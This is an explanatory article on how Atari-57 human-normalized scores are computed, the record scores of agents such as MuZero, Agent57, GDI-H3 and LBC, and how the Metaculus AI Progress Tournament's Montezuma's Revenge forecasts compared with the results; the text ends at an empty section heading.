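# Atari-57 human-normalized scores and the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

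## What did the tournament ask about Atari games, and how is the score measured?

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console that went on sale in 1977. Since the early 2010s, AI researchers have used its games to test agents, which are AI systems that choose actions in a game and learn from the score. The games take little compute to simulate, and each has a built-in score. Researchers usually compare agents on a fixed set of 57 games called Atari-57. A good result may be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, so they first convert each result to a human-normalized score, where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%.

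Between December 2020 and April 2021, users of the website Metaculus forecast how well AI systems would do on a range of benchmarks (standard tests) by set dates in the following years. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the site as a forecasting platform that keeps score for thousands of forecasters and aggregates their predictions. On a yes-or-no question, a user enters a probability. On a question about a quantity, such as a game score, the user spreads probability over a range of possible values. Metaculus then publishes an aggregate of these distributions, called the community prediction, which gives recent forecasts more weight.

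### The tournament

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the tournament as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It commissioned the forecasts in 2019, according to its later analysis of how they turned out, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). The first questions opened in December 2020. On the tournament's main page, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Metaculus, 2020), the organizers said they aimed to collect a large set of AI forecasts over different time spans and use them to train models that combine forecasts well. The advisory board included Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field.

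The tournament offered $50,000 in prizes: $23,500 across three rounds of questions, $20,000 (the Bayes Prize) shared by the five best forecasters across all rounds, and $6,500 (the Dreyfus Prize) for essays. All questions in a round had the same target date, and forecasters had to estimate what the state of a benchmark or other indicator would be on that day.

| Round | Prize money | Forecasts accepted | Target date |
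|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | $7,000 | 14 December 2020 to 13 February 2021 | 14 June 2021 |
| Hill Climbing | $9,000 | 14 January to 13 March 2021 | 14 January 2022 |
| Deep Learning | $7,500 | 13 February to 14 April 2021 | 14 February 2023 |

The dates in the middle column come from one question page per round: a first-round page from Metaculus (2020) and the two Atari pages described below. Metaculus' *Contests*, a page of retired leaderboards, gives dates that differ by a few days, except that its first round runs to 15 June 2021, the day after that round's target date. The gap between a question's close and its target date matters for reading the forecasts, because nobody could revise a forecast during it. The gap was about four months in the first round, ten in the second and twenty-two in the third. A paper that appeared in May 2021 could therefore change the answer to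 a third-round question but not the forecasts.

Some questions looked much further ahead. The organizers called them "out-of-sample" because their answers would arrive only after the judges had ranked the forecasters and paid the prizes. For example, a Metaculus question from February 2021 about miniImageNet, a test of recognizing images from very few examples, is due to resolve (receive its official answer) on 13 December 2026. A companion page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress — Long-horizons, Out-of-Sample Questions, and the Dreyfus Prize*, gives the rules for these questions. The organizers thought these might be the most important questions of the tournament. Anyone who wanted a prize had to answer them all, but the answers had no effect on the ranking. Because careless answers carried no penalty, a long-range forecast from this source probably deserves less trust than a forecast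 for 2021 or 2022 from the same people, even apart from the greater difficulty of seeing that far ahead.

Hypermind, a forecasting company, put the questions to its own participants in parallel. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $121,124, more than twice the Metaculus prize fund. *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021), a record from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to March 2021, when all three Metaculus rounds had already opened. The contract covered hardware and supercomputing, benchmark performance, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Prieto sorted the Metaculus questions into similar categories (compute, benchmarks, counts of research papers, and economic indicators) and left the Hypermind forecasts out of the analysis.

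Games were therefore a small part of a broad programme. Most of the benchmark questions were about image recognition or language, where forecasters could look up a leaderboard and see results improving steadily.

### The Atari questions on record

A search found no Atari-57 question page from the tournament. If Metaculus did post such a question, its wording, its permitted range of answers, and the publication or leaderboard used to settle it are unknown, as is whether it used the mean or median score.

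An Atari-57 question might still exist in two places. The first is among the tournament questions that had not resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto counted 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved by then. Two of those 69 concern Atari games, and both are about a single game, so an Atari-57 question could be among the other 42. The second is a separate section of the Metaculus site, which the search did not cover. Metaculus ran an earlier series of AI questions there in late 2019 and early 2020, for a mixed group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts, and did not publish them on the main site. Even a similarly worded question from that series would belong to a different exercise with different participants. The site's later collection of benchmark questions, *AI Technical Benchmarks*, is a less likely source. The examples in its description are ImageNet, MATH, QuALITY and WikiText,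 which test image recognition, mathematics and language.

Both questions on record are about Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player guides an explorer through an underground temple, past skulls and pits, to collect keys and treasure. It is one of the 57 games and for years was among the hardest for AI. An agent that learns from the score needs to score now and then by luck, but in this game the first points come only after a long sequence of correct moves. Random play hardly ever gets that far, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

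The second-round question, Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was about the highest score as of 14 January 2022 by "any ML [machine learning] model that is un-augmented with domain knowledge". It opened on 14 January 2021 and closed to forecasts on 13 March. Metaculus scheduled the resolution for 22 March 2022, 67 days after the target date, which presumably left time to check what researchers had published by then.

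The third-round question, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), has the same content in a different word order and a target date of 14 February 2023. Forecasters could answer from 13 February to 14 April 2021. The range on the page runs from about 43,800 to 1.5 million points. Forecasters could also put probability on a result above this range, but the page shows no such option for a result below it. That makes sense if the lower end was the best qualifying score when the question opened, since a record cannot fall. But if nobody then improved on the record, the correct answer would lie exactly at the lower end of the range, where a smooth probability curve is a poor way to express "no change".

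Two phrases in these titles could greatly change the answer. One excludes agents that use domain knowledge. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a programmer can tell the agent where the explorer is standing, which room it is in, or how many keys it holds, and such help can raise the score enormously. But nearly every game-playing system has some settings that its designers chose with Atari games in mind, and it is unclear from the titles alone how much of that Metaculus would accept.

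The title also includes the phrase "highest score". Researchers normally report an agent's average score over many episodes, where an episode is one play of the game from start to finish. An agent's best episode can score far above that average, and someone reading the title literally might expect the best episode to count.

Both questions are in raw game points, not human-normalized scores. Anyone with the game's random and human reference scores could easily convert the forecasts. The conversion keeps values in the same order, so the median forecast in points becomes the median forecast in percent. The result would still describe only one of the 57 games. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a breakthrough on Montezuma's Revenge and no progress on the other games, or the reverse.

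A third question from the same months, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), is easy to confuse with these. It opened on 31 January 2021, its answer is a date, and it limits the learning to 30 minutes. Nothing connects it with the tournament, and it concerns the speed of learning, which a record score doesn't measure.

### The human-normalized score

For each game, researchers need three numbers: the agent's score, the score that random button-pressing achieves, and the score of a human reference player. The formula is

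human-normalized score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In an invented game, random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 3,200. The human is 1,000 points better than random play and the agent is 3,000 points better, so the agent's human-normalized score is 300%. Dividing 3,200 by 1,200 would give 267%, but that would credit the agent with the 200 points that random play earns. An agent with 100 points, which is worse than random play, would have a human-normalized score of −10%.

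The scale has no upper limit, and a score depends heavily on the gap between the human's result and random play. Suppose that in a second invented game, random play earns 10 points and the human earns 20. Each extra point then adds 10 percentage points to an agent's score, compared with 0.1 in the first game, so an agent with 1,010 points scores 10,000%. The agent may have found a safe way to keep collecting points until the game ends, while the human was still getting used to the controls.

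The score depends a good deal on who the human players were. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, looked into this when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its agent Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games. Grace wanted to know whether the announcement settled a question from a 2016 survey, which asked AI researchers when AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. For at least 49 of the games, the reference players were professional testers. They practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. Their average score is the 100% mark.

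"Professional" may suggest more skill than this. Two hours is enough to learn an arcade game's rules and some of its tricks, but devoted players spend years on a favourite and reach scores many times higher. An agent at 100% plays about as well as a competent newcomer. If researchers replaced the human score in the first invented game with a world record of 50,200 points, the agent's 3,200 points would drop from 300% to 6%. Either reference point is legitimate, but "superhuman" play means something quite different under each.

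The five-minute limit on human play can also raise an agent's score, because in some games a player who stays alive keeps earning points at a steady rate. A human who earns 100 points a minute and stops after five minutes scores 500. An agent that plays no better but is allowed to continue for half an hour scores 3,000. If random play earns nothing, the agent's human-normalized score is 600%, and the longer session accounts for everything above 100%.

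The formula also doesn't account for how much an agent trained. Researchers measure training in frames, the screen images the agent has received, and two agents can have the same score even if one needed a hundred times as many frames as the other. This is reasonable for a record table, but it means a laboratory can raise the record by paying for more computation, with no new idea about learning. Anyone forecasting the record therefore has to consider budgets as well as methods.

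### Mean and median

An agent tested on Atari-57 has 57 human-normalized scores, but a forecasting question needs a single number. That number is usually either the mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by 57, or the median, which is the middle score (the 29th) when all 57 are ranked.

The mean and median can be far apart. If an agent scored 50%, 100%, 150%, 200% and 10,000% on five games, its mean would be 2,100% and its median 150%. The agent would seem about twenty times as good as the human by the mean, but only moderately better by the median. The median better describes a typical game here, because four of the five scores are at or below 200% and almost all of the mean comes from the 10,000% score.

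The mean and the median also respond to different kinds of progress. If the agent doubles its best score to 20,000%, the mean rises to 4,100% and the median doesn't change. If it instead raises its worst score from 50% to 100%, which may be the harder and more interesting achievement, the mean rises only to 2,110% and the median again doesn't change. Raising the middle score from 150% to 199% increases the median by 49 percentage points and the mean by less than ten.

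The mean and median can even rank two agents in opposite order. A second agent that scores 300% on all five games has a mean and median of 300%, which is twice the first agent's median but only a seventh of its mean.

With 57 games, a single result has less weight, but it can still distort the mean. One score of 10,000% adds about 175 percentage points to the mean, so an agent could play the other 56 games no better than chance and still have a mean well above the human level.

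Neither the median nor the mean shows whether an agent fails badly at a few games, because the median ignores the lowest scores and high scores can offset them in the mean. For that reason, DeepMind (2020) also reported the 5th percentile for Agent57, which among 57 games lies between the third- and fourth-lowest scores. An agent has to do well on nearly every game to raise this figure, and on DeepMind's chart Agent57 was the only agent above the average human. A hard game such as Montezuma's Revenge can affect the 5th percentile considerably while an agent still fails at it, but it affects the median only by falling above or below the middle.

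A forecaster predicting "the best human-normalized score on Atari-57" needs to know whether the score is a mean or a median. Different agents can hold the two records, and a new paper can break only one of them. The mean and median can also differ so much that a forecast of 2,000% could be sensible for the mean but absurd for the median.

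## What Atari-57 scores had AI systems reached by the question dates?

While Metaculus was accepting forecasts, the best mean human-normalized score on Atari-57 was roughly 5,000%, and the best median was just over 2,000%. In June 2021, three days before the first target date, a new paper reported a mean nearly twice as high. The best median stayed the same from March 2020 through the last target date in February 2023.

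### How MuZero plans with a model it has learned

DeepMind built most of the relevant agents. Its 2019 agent R2D2 plays many copies of a game at once and learns which actions lead to points, but it can't look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, an agent that can.

Chess programs have long used the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. MuZero isn't given the rules, so it learns from play to predict the results of its actions. Its neural network has three parts. The first turns recent screen images into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the points the action will earn. The third uses any hidden state to estimate which actions look promising and how many points are still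 to come.

To choose an action, MuZero applies the second part repeatedly, without acting in the game, to simulate several steps ahead. In Atari it runs 50 of these simulations per decision, with more of the later ones following branches that looked good in earlier ones. It then favours the action it tried most often.

The network trains on stored play. It predicts five steps ahead, and training corrects it wherever its predictions differ from the points the game gave or the actions the search favored. The search usually finds better actions than the network would pick alone, so the network keeps learning from play slightly better than its own. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the screen, so the model can ignore scenery that doesn't affect the score.

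MuZero's lookahead mattered less during play than during training. The trained agent played well with one simulation per decision and improved little with more than about 100. It beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games. On Venture, where points are hard to find, it did no better than random play, because a model can't be used to plan toward rewards that never came up in training.

### How Agent57 passed the human baseline on every game

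*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on the games where other agents failed. In some, such as Pitfall! and Private Eye, an agent may need hundreds of actions to score its first points, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Skiing is difficult because the game gives its reward only at the end of the run, after adding five seconds for each missed gate, so the agent can hardly tell which turn lost it time.

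Agent57 first needs a reason to explore when the game gives no points. It gets a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the current episode, and the bonus shrinks as they become familiar over the whole of training. The reward it tries to maximize is

total reward = game points + β × novelty bonus

The agent mostly explores when β is large and only seeks points when β is zero. Agent57 uses a range of β values to learn 32 policies (ways of choosing actions), from very exploratory to purely score-seeking.

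The policies also differ in how much weight they give to later points. Each has a discount factor γ between 0.99 and 0.9999, and a point n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value. A point 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value at 0.99 and about 90% at 0.9999. Skiing needs the high setting, but training became unstable when Badia and colleagues used it for every game.

A controller therefore picks one policy at the start of each episode. It tracks the game points each policy has earned over the last 160 episodes and adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried. Half the time it picks at random, so that it can detect when a rarely used policy has become useful. In Skiing it soon settled on a far-sighted policy. In James Bond it began with exploratory, short-sighted policies and later moved towards score-seeking ones.

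Agent57 also uses separate networks to predict game points and novelty, because in a shared network the larger of the two can mask the smaller. In Surround, separating them raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game it passed was Skiing, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Agent57 then scored only 101% of the baseline on that game.

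For comparison, Badia and colleagues added a controller similar to Agent57's to R2D2, without the novelty bonus. This variant, R2D2 (bandit), passed the baseline on only 54 games, fewer than Agent57, but had a higher mean and median score.

### What the later agents changed

Two DeepMind papers from April 2021 describe methods intended to get good results with far less play. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) covers MuZero Reanalyse, which returns to stored positions from old games, repeats the search with the newest network and trains on the improved answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this process in detail. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps a learned model but looks only one step ahead, so it needs much less computation.

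GDI-H3 came from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. It blends two policies, and a controller adjusts how random each policy is and how much weight it gets (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021, *GDI*). The agent has no novelty bonus. Fan and Xiao (2022) presented the same agent in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, with almost identical scores.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) describes MEME, DeepMind's faster version of Agent57. In MEME, all the policies learn from each other's play, and training is stable enough to take in new information sooner. MEME passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang et al., 2023) describes LBC, developed at Tsinghua and Huawei, which extends GDI-H3's approach to a blend of three separately trained policies.

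### The published scores

| Agent | Published | Mean | Median | Games above human | Training frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | May 2019 | 4,024.9% | 1,920.6% | 52 | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 4,999.2% | 2,041.1% | 51 | 20 billion |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | 4,766.3% | 1,933.5% | 57 | 90 billion |
| R2D2 (bandit) | March 2020 | 5,461.7% | 2,357.9% | 54 | – |
| MuZero Reanalyse | April 2021 | 2,856% | 1,047% | 49 | 200 million |
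| Muesli | April 2021 | 2,523% | 1,041% | 52 | 200 million |
| GDI-H3 | June 2021 | 9,621.0% | 1,146.4% | – | 200 million |
| GDI-H3, 2022 version | June 2022 | 9,620.3% | 1,146.4% | – | 200 million |
| MEME | September 2022 | 4,087% | 1,185% | 57 | 1 billion |
| LBC | May 2023 | 10,077.5% | 1,665.6% | 51 | 1 billion |

A dash marks a figure that a search did not find. Most means and medians come from the paper that introduced the agent, but R2D2's scores and frames come from Schrittwieser and colleagues, and MuZero Reanalyse's median comes from Hessel and colleagues. Agent57's frames come from Kapturowski and colleagues, as do the means and game counts for MuZero Reanalyse and Muesli. The game counts for R2D2 and MuZero come from Badia and colleagues, and LBC's game count is tallied from its game-by-game scores.

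Second-hand figures are not always reliable. Badia and colleagues list MuZero with a mean of 5,661.8% and a median of 2,381.5%, both well above the figures in its own paper. An error in one game's score may explain much of the difference in the mean. Badia and colleagues list 27,469% for MuZero on Beam Rider, while Fan, Zhuang and colleagues list 2,745%, and that difference alone would add 434 percentage points to the mean. It wouldn't affect the median, so something else must differ too.

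### The best results at each target date

The best mean as of 14 June 2021 depends on whether GDI-H3 counts, since its paper had appeared only three days earlier, after all three rounds had closed to forecasts. With GDI-H3, the best mean was 9,621%. Without it, the best was 5,462%, from R2D2 (bandit), or 4,999%, from MuZero, if experimental variants are also excluded. The GDI-H3 score is uncertain because the paper now online is a revision from January 2022, and the June 2021 version may have had different figures.

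By the second target date, 14 January 2022, GDI-H3 had been public for seven months, and its mean score of about 9,620% was the highest. It was still the highest on 14 February 2023, because MEME, from September 2022, had scored far lower. LBC's 10,078% appeared in May 2023, three months after the February target date. In the LBC paper, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues call MEME "concurrent work", so they may have had their result well before that date, but it would have raised the record by only about 5%.

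The systems rank quite differently by median. GDI-H3's 1,146% and LBC's 1,666% are both below MuZero's 2,041%. The best median on all three dates was therefore R2D2 (bandit)'s 2,358%, or MuZero's 2,041% if R2D2 (bandit) is excluded, whether or not GDI-H3 and LBC count.

The high means depend heavily on one game, James Bond. The human reference player scored only 274 points more than random play in it, so every 274 points an agent earns add 100 percentage points to its human-normalized score. LBC reached 227,638%, which accounts for 40% of its overall mean. Without James Bond, LBC's mean over the other 56 games is about 6,190%, compared with 3,960% for Agent57, which reduces LBC's lead from a factor of 2.1 to 1.6. Fan, Xiao and Huang also list James Bond among the games in which GDI-H3 set a record score, so GDI-H3's mean is probably inflated in the same way.

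LBC also remains below the human baseline on six games, including Montezuma's Revenge (53%), Private Eye (22%) and Pitfall! (3%). The mean score therefore rose without agents mastering the hardest games.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The agents differ most obviously in how much they played. GDI-H3 trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and MuZero trained on 100 times as many. Among the agents with 200 million frames, GDI-H3 has the highest median, though by less than 10%. MuZero Reanalyse and Muesli are too close to rank. Hessel and colleagues report medians of 1,047% for MuZero Reanalyse and 1,041% for Muesli, but Kapturowski and colleagues, working from the published scores for each game, report 1,006% for MuZero Reanalyse and 1,077% for Muesli.

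Those two agents also faced a harder test. Atari games have little built-in randomness, so an agent could in principle memorize a winning series of button presses. To prevent this, some researchers use "sticky actions", where the console ignores the agent's choice at random moments and repeats its previous action. Hessel and colleagues used sticky actions for Muesli, and the MuZero Reanalyse result they compare it with used them too. LBC's tests used only a random pause at the start of each episode. MEME's main results don't include sticky actions either, though Kapturowski and colleagues got similar results with them.

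Time limits also affect the comparison, because LBC could play each episode for up to 30 minutes while the human testers had to stop after five. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues describe the 30-minute limit as standard in earlier work. Some games also seem to have a maximum score. Seven of LBC's raw scores are exactly 999,999, probably the most a six-digit counter can show, so no future agent could improve on them.

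Researchers also differ on which score to report. Agent57's figure for each game is the highest it reached at any point in training, so a lucky peak can raise the score. That method would raise LBC's median from 1,666% to 1,934%, about the same as Agent57's 1,933.5%.

Fan, Xiao and Huang prefer to compare agents with human world records because the usual human baseline is so low. GDI-H3 beat the record in 22 games and Agent57 in 18, and LBC later beat it in 24. On a scale where 100% is the world record in each game, GDI-H3 has a mean of 154% and Agent57 126%, but their medians are only 51% and 44%, or about half the record on a typical game.

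A variant called SABER limits how much any one game can contribute. On this measure, Agent57 has a higher mean (76%) than GDI-H3 (71%). *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists LBC at 76.7%, almost the same as Agent57's 76.3%, although LBC's ordinary mean is more than twice as high. Most of the apparent progress in the mean since 2020 therefore comes from very high scores in a few games.

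### The record in late 2026 and the move to less play

A search of papers up to October 2026 found no agent with a higher mean than LBC on the full set of 57 games, so LBC probably still holds the record. LBC's own paper reports a mean of 10,078%, while *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* gives 11,236%. The search also found no median above those from 2019 and 2020. It could have missed a result, but few researchers now seem to be trying for the record. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) presents an agent with a mean of 3,133% and a median of 409% on 56 games. These scores would have been unremarkable in 2019, but the paper aimed to beat other methods under its own test conditions, and it did so comfortably.

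Recent papers put more weight on fair comparison. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) covers all 57 games with 200 million frames and sticky actions, and uses final scores instead of the best ones. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses the same frame limit but tests only a selection of difficult games. Besides the mean and median, it reports the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and so ignores extreme scores like those in James Bond. Its ranking still depends on the period measured, since two older agents, IQN and Rainbow, swap ranks if the score covers all of training instead of the last tenth.

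Other researchers have cut the amount of play much further. The Atari 100K test allows an agent 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play and about as long as the human testers practiced. Many papers use this test, including *From Observations to Events* (2026). Scores after so little play vary widely between games. According to Fan, Zhuang and colleagues' tables, an agent called EfficientZero reached 1,432% on Breakout but only 8% on Alien.

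*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the 26 games in Atari 100K with their reference scores. Kapturowski and colleagues object that allowing so little training pushes researchers towards games where the first points are easy to find, and they doubt that an agent could learn some of the other games in that time. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, which were among the last games Agent57 mastered, are not on the list.

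## How did the forecasts compare with the results, and how were the questions resolved?

No Atari-57 question is on record, so there is no forecast or resolution to compare with the agents' results, either for the tournament's three target dates or for a later date in 2024 or December 2026. Prieto's table of the 69 resolved questions does not list one either. The closest evidence comes from the tournament's two questions about Montezuma's Revenge, which have both forecasts and official answers.

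Both questions resolved at 43,791 points, the bottom of the allowed range. Apparently nobody had published a qualifying score above the record that stood when the questions opened. Forecasters had thought this outcome quite likely for January 2022, but for February 2023 they were split between little or no change and a score above a million.

### Two forecasts for one game

| | January 2022, Metaculus prediction | February 2023, Metaculus prediction | February 2023, community prediction |
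|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 44,322 | 98,544 | 137,400 |
| Median | 45,357 | 1,483,982 | 1,084,000 |
| Upper quartile | 140,920 | 1,501,456 | above 1.5 million |
| Result | 43,791 | 43,791 | 43,791 |
| Log score | 6.82 | 5.34 | – |
| Forecasters | 42 | 35 | 35 |

A forecast's quartiles and median divide the possible results into four ranges, each with a 25% chance, so the forecast gives a 50% chance that the result falls between the two quartiles. The Metaculus prediction is a second aggregate of the same users' forecasts. According to Metaculus, it gives more weight to people who have forecast well in the past, then makes the combined forecast more extreme to correct for common human biases. Prieto's log scores cover only this aggregate, as it stood when each question closed.

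In the January 2022 forecast, half the probability lay within 1,566 points of the existing record, and another quarter lay above 140,920, more than triple that record. This is a reasonable way to express that the record would probably not change but that a breakthrough was possible.

The February 2023 forecast had a peak at each end of the range. A quarter of the probability lay below 98,544 points, and another quarter lay between 1,483,982 and 1,501,456, at the top. The median was therefore about 34 times the eventual result, whereas the median for January 2022 missed by only 4%.

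Forecasters had some reason to consider a huge jump in scores. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reported improving the best score on the game roughly a hundredfold, and said that the system, Go-Explore, could benefit from human domain knowledge. A forecaster might have expected another such jump by 2023, or suspected that Metaculus would be lenient about what counts as domain knowledge.

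The incentives may have differed as well. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, the organizers told participants that questions running past about mid-February 2022 wouldn't count toward overall performance. But the third round had its own prizes, so it is unclear how much a poor forecast for February 2023 could have cost anyone.

The community median for 2023 was about 400,000 points lower than the median of the Metaculus prediction, although both aggregates draw on the same 35 people. Most of the gap arises because the forecast puts so much probability at the two ends and little in the middle, so a small change in the forecasters' weights can move the median a long way. According to Metaculus' question page, the community prediction gave a 38.9% probability to scores above 1.5 million. Moving another 11 percentage points from lower scores to that range would have raised its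 median from 1.08 million to about 1.5 million. Neither median is a good guide to what forecasters believed, and perhaps nobody thought a score near 1.08 million was especially likely.

### Why a forecast so far off could score so well

The log score depends on how much probability a forecast put at the true answer, compared with a forecast that spreads it evenly over the range:

log score = log(forecast density at the answer / uniform density)

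Density here means probability per point of game score. A forecast scores zero if it equals the uniform forecast, above zero if it has more density than the uniform forecast at the answer, and below zero if it has less. The formula doesn't use the forecast's median.

Suppose a range has 1,000 equal slots, so that a uniform forecast gives each slot 0.1%, and the answer falls in the lowest slot. One forecaster put 20% on the lowest slot and 80% on the highest. Their median is at the opposite end of the range from the answer, but they gave the correct slot 200 times the uniform probability, so they score the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3. Another forecaster expected a modest rise and spread all the probability evenly over slots 2 to 101. Their median is only 5% of the range from the answer, but their score is minus infinity because they gave the lowest slot zero probability.

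The 2023 question worked in much the same way. Its log score of 5.34 means that the forecast's probability density at the result was about 208 times the uniform density if the logarithm is natural, or about 40 times if its base is 2. For the January 2022 question, which scored 6.82, the density was about 916 or 113 times as high. The 6.82 was the highest log score among Prieto's 69 questions, and the 5.34 was the fourth-highest.

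Forecasters could reach such densities because the range's lower bound was exactly the existing record, so anyone who expected no change could place a narrow peak there. A narrower peak was higher, so two people who were equally sure of "no change" could get quite different scores. In notes on the two questions, Prieto warns that the figures are somewhat artificial because the result matched the lower bound.

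The 2023 forecast looks much worse on other measures. To test for bias, Prieto calculated how much probability each forecast had placed below the true value. The figure was 0% for both Atari questions, because forecasters could not place any probability below the bottom of the range. Both forecasts therefore count as extremely overoptimistic in this test, even though the January 2022 forecast had half its probability within 4% of the result.

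Metaculus used another measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), in its 2023 analysis of its AI questions. A forecast gives a probability that the result will be at or below each possible threshold in the range, and the CRPS is the average squared error of these probabilities. Lower scores are better, and the score depends on the whole shape of the forecast. For a result at the very bottom of the range, a uniform forecast scores 0.33. The 2023 Metaculus prediction does worse, scoring about 0.41 if its probability was spread evenly between the known quartiles.

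The Montezuma's Revenge forecasts allowed well for the possibility that the record would not change, but the 2023 median would have badly misled anyone who used it to plan for what AI would achieve. The forecasts are also little guide to progress across all 57 games, because the best mean score on Atari-57 rose by more than three quarters after the questions closed, while the record on this one game did not change.

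### How reliable the official answers are

Metaculus' page for the 2023 question gives the same answer as Prieto's table, 43,791. A search did not show which paper the figure came from or whether any forecaster contested it.

Prieto's table and Metaculus' question pages don't always give the same result. For an index of image-classification performance in January 2022, the table has 123.71 and the question page has 121.13. The Metaculus forecast had a median of 123.46, which looks almost perfect against the first figure and slightly optimistic against the second. Both results lie between the forecast's quartiles, and the difference probably matters little here, but it could matter a great deal for a narrow forecast.

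Prieto found other problems with resolutions. On Cityscapes, a test in which AI labels every part of a street scene, the official result for June 2021 didn't match the public leaderboard, and neither did the starting record implied by the question. For WikiText-103, a test of predicting text, the question's fine print restricted how a model could have been trained. The leaderboard included models that broke this rule, so forecasters struggled to find the relevant record. The ban on domain knowledge in the Atari questions could have caused the same problem, because a table of records doesn't necessarily show whether an agent used such knowledge.

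### The tournament's wider record

Across the 69 resolved questions, the Metaculus prediction had a mean log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on the site. About 70% of the forecasts did better than a uniform forecast. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance, and suggested that the questions may have been unusually hard or that forecasters may have been less careful, despite the prize money.

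A few extreme scores have a large effect on that mean. The two Atari questions supply about a quarter of the total, and without them the mean would be roughly 0.54. Two questions about the price of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, scored −8.07 and −5.67 after a shortage drove prices up. Removing only those two would raise the mean to about 0.93. The median score, 0.868, better represents a typical question.

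Forecasters generally underestimated progress on benchmarks. Of the 32 benchmark results in Prieto's table, 15 fell in the most optimistic quarter of the forecast distribution and 7 in the most pessimistic quarter. Unbiased forecasts would have put about eight in each. Both Atari results were among the 7, contrary to the general pattern.

Forecasters more often underestimated progress, as they did on COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs. When the June 2021 question about COCO closed to forecasts, the middle half of the Metaculus prediction ran only from 57.32 to 57.61. A new paper appeared about a month later, and the question resolved at 58.70. Forecasters had treated a few months of little progress as a sign that the record would hold. Prieto suspected the same mistake on several other benchmarks, and considered the eventual improvements unsurprising given the trend over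 several years. On Montezuma's Revenge in 2023, by contrast, forecasters gave too much probability to a large improvement that did not happen.

Outside the benchmarks, forecasters tended to overestimate growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators. For example, they expected 8,769 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that produces Atari agents, in the two years to February 2023. Researchers posted 7,202. For a related question that runs to 1 January 2027, Metaculus' page shows a community median of about 34,800 preprints over roughly six years. Researchers posted 3,375 in the first year, so they would need to average more than 6,000 a year after that to reach the median.

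Prieto was cautious about reading this as "AI advances quickly on benchmarks while its wider effects lag". Some of the other indicators may have little to do with AI progress. The world's largest supercomputers, for instance, mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Prieto thought that period felt different from the one that followed. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the results when Prieto published them.

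Scores were no worse on questions with a longer wait between close and resolution, and no better on questions with more forecasters. Forecasts in the earlier AI series on Metaculus' separate site scored higher, with a mean of 1.766, but that average covers only 11 questions about quantities, and those questions may have been easier.

### An earlier check, and questions that never resolved

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organization Rethink Priorities, examined AI questions from Metaculus' main site and its separate AI section. Of 16 resolved questions about quantities, 14 had results outside the middle half of the forecast, compared with the eight expected from a well-calibrated forecaster. If the questions were independent, 14 or more would happen by luck only about once in 480 tries, but AI questions are often linked, so the true odds are probably less extreme.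 Eight results fell on the side of faster or less safe AI development and eight on the other, which suggests that forecasters were overconfident rather than consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

The tournament forecasts look better by this standard. In Prieto's table, 38 of the 69 results fall outside the middle half, close to the expected half, but the share is higher for the benchmark questions, at 22 of 32. Part of the improvement may come from timing, because Dillon used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, while Prieto used the final ones, which could draw on more information.

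Both analyses depend on questions having official answers. Dillon reported that the person who wrote many overdue questions in the AI section planned to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, then added 18 months later that this had not happened. Unresolved questions don't count toward anyone's score, so if they are the ones whose answers are hardest to establish, the published record covers an unrepresentative set.

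Metaculus' separate question about learning Montezuma's Revenge within 30 minutes doesn't have this deadline problem because it can stay open until January 2035. The community estimate was at one point 29 April 2026, which has now passed.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

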